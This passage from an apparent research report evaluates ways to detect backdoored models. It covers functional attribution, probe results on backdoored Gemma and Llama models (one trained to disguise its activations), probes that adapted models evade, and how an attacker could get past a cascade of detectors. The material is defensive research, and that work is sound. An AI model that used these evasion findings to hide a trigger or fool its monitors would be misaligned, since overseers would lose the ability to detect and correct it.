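| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
| New, clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New, triggered | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Across altered copies of the model, a clean input's loss rises and falls with a trusted input's, but a triggered input's loss does not. This suggests that the clean and trusted inputs rely on the same weights. In the simplest version, an input's score is the average correlation between its loss and the losses of all the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious. The score measures how inputs depend on each other across these copies, whereas this report is about how features depend on each other across inputs.

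The theory depends on how sensitive the model is to different changes in its weights. In *sharp* directions, a small change damages the model's answers to trusted inputs. In *flat* directions, it makes almost no difference. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor which leaves normal behaviour intact must rely mostly on flat directions. The covariance between the losses on a trusted input z and a new input x is approximately

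g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

where each g is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that input's loss fastest. H measures sharpness on the trusted inputs, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the copies may move from the original.

Suppose the copies have a variance of 0.01 in one sharp direction and 1 in one flat direction. A trusted input with gradient (3, 0) and a clean input with gradient (2, 0) have a correlation of 1. A triggered input with gradient (0, 2) has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input. The gradients of real triggered inputs won't lie entirely in the flat direction, but a gradient of (1, 2) still has a correlation of only about 0.05 with the trusted input's gradient.

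The researchers tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They used a rating that is 0.5 for a defence with no effect and 1 for one that stops an otherwise perfect attack without reducing accuracy. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. When poisoned examples made up only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that screen inputs, including their own, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do.

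The results for language models are AUROCs, so they don't depend on a threshold. The fixed-string results come from the longest-trained models.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
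| Trained to disguise its activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage is small for fixed strings and large for the software-engineer backdoor, which requires the model to infer the user's job from a biography. On the disguised backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance did poorly, but another activation detector, TED, still scored 0.910. TED uses the topology of how inputs are arranged, not how features depend on each other. The test excluded triggered inputs on which the backdoor failed and clean inputs on which the model misbehaved, which may have made detection easier.

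The disguised model was trained to evade detectors that read activations, not functional attribution. Functional attribution's perfect score on this model therefore shows that the disguise doesn't carry over to a different kind of signal, but the test doesn't measure how the method would do against an attacker who targeted it directly.

Functional attribution also needs trusted inputs that the model processes normally, and a model with a hidden objective may have none. The method still worked when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger, though its accuracy declined gradually. It takes much more computation than reading activations once.

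### Undisclosed and varied detectors

A defender could keep the detector secret, or use one that the attacker did not prepare for. Westphal and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a slightly different detector isn't enough. Their attacker prepared only for linear probes, yet the adapted models also evaded a small neural network. Both detectors were meant to recover the same secret from the same activations, so hiding it from one may have hidden it from the other.

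Changing the test inputs worked better. Westphal and colleagues' theorem implies that a model can evade detection only if the wording of the text can vary, so they built a dataset with a fixed sentence template in which only the topic words change. Both probes then detected all five adapted models.

The earlier exclusive-or example shows why this can work. C is uncorrelated with A in that example because B fires on half of all inputs. If the defender chooses inputs on which B never fires, C becomes a copy of A and the correlation is 1. A dependency method could do the same by measuring correlations separately for each sentence template, much as Hudson and Shojaie adjust for covariates. But the defender has to guess which property of the text to hold fixed.

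These five models had not adapted to the template, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who expected the template. Westphal and colleagues also set their alarm threshold using the original models, not harmless fine-tunes. Harmless fine-tunes caused many false alarms for Soopal and colleagues' probes.

### Combining detectors

Combining detectors can help when they miss different models. Before the attacker adapted, the linear probe missed one of Westphal and colleagues' five models and the neural network probe missed another, but together they caught all five. After the attacker adapted, both probes missed every model, so combining them did not help.

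Methods that use different signals should be harder to evade together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every input with an activation detector, which takes little compute, and using functional attribution to check the inputs it flags, but they have not tested this combination. Suppose the activation detector catches 95% of triggered inputs and flags 10% of clean ones, while functional attribution catches 98% and flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the pair catches about 93% of triggered inputs and flags 0.1% of clean ones, and functional attribution, which takes more compute, runs on only about a tenth of the traffic.

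However, an attacker then needs to evade only the first detector. If disguised activations cut its detection rate to 30%, the pair catches at most 30%, however good the second detector is. Running both detectors on every input and flagging whatever either one flags would avoid this weakness, but it would take more compute and raise more false alarms.

Such a combination could include a dependency test, but the test would probably not fail independently of other activation detectors. If an attacker makes the activations on triggered inputs look normal, the correlations computed from them may look normal too.
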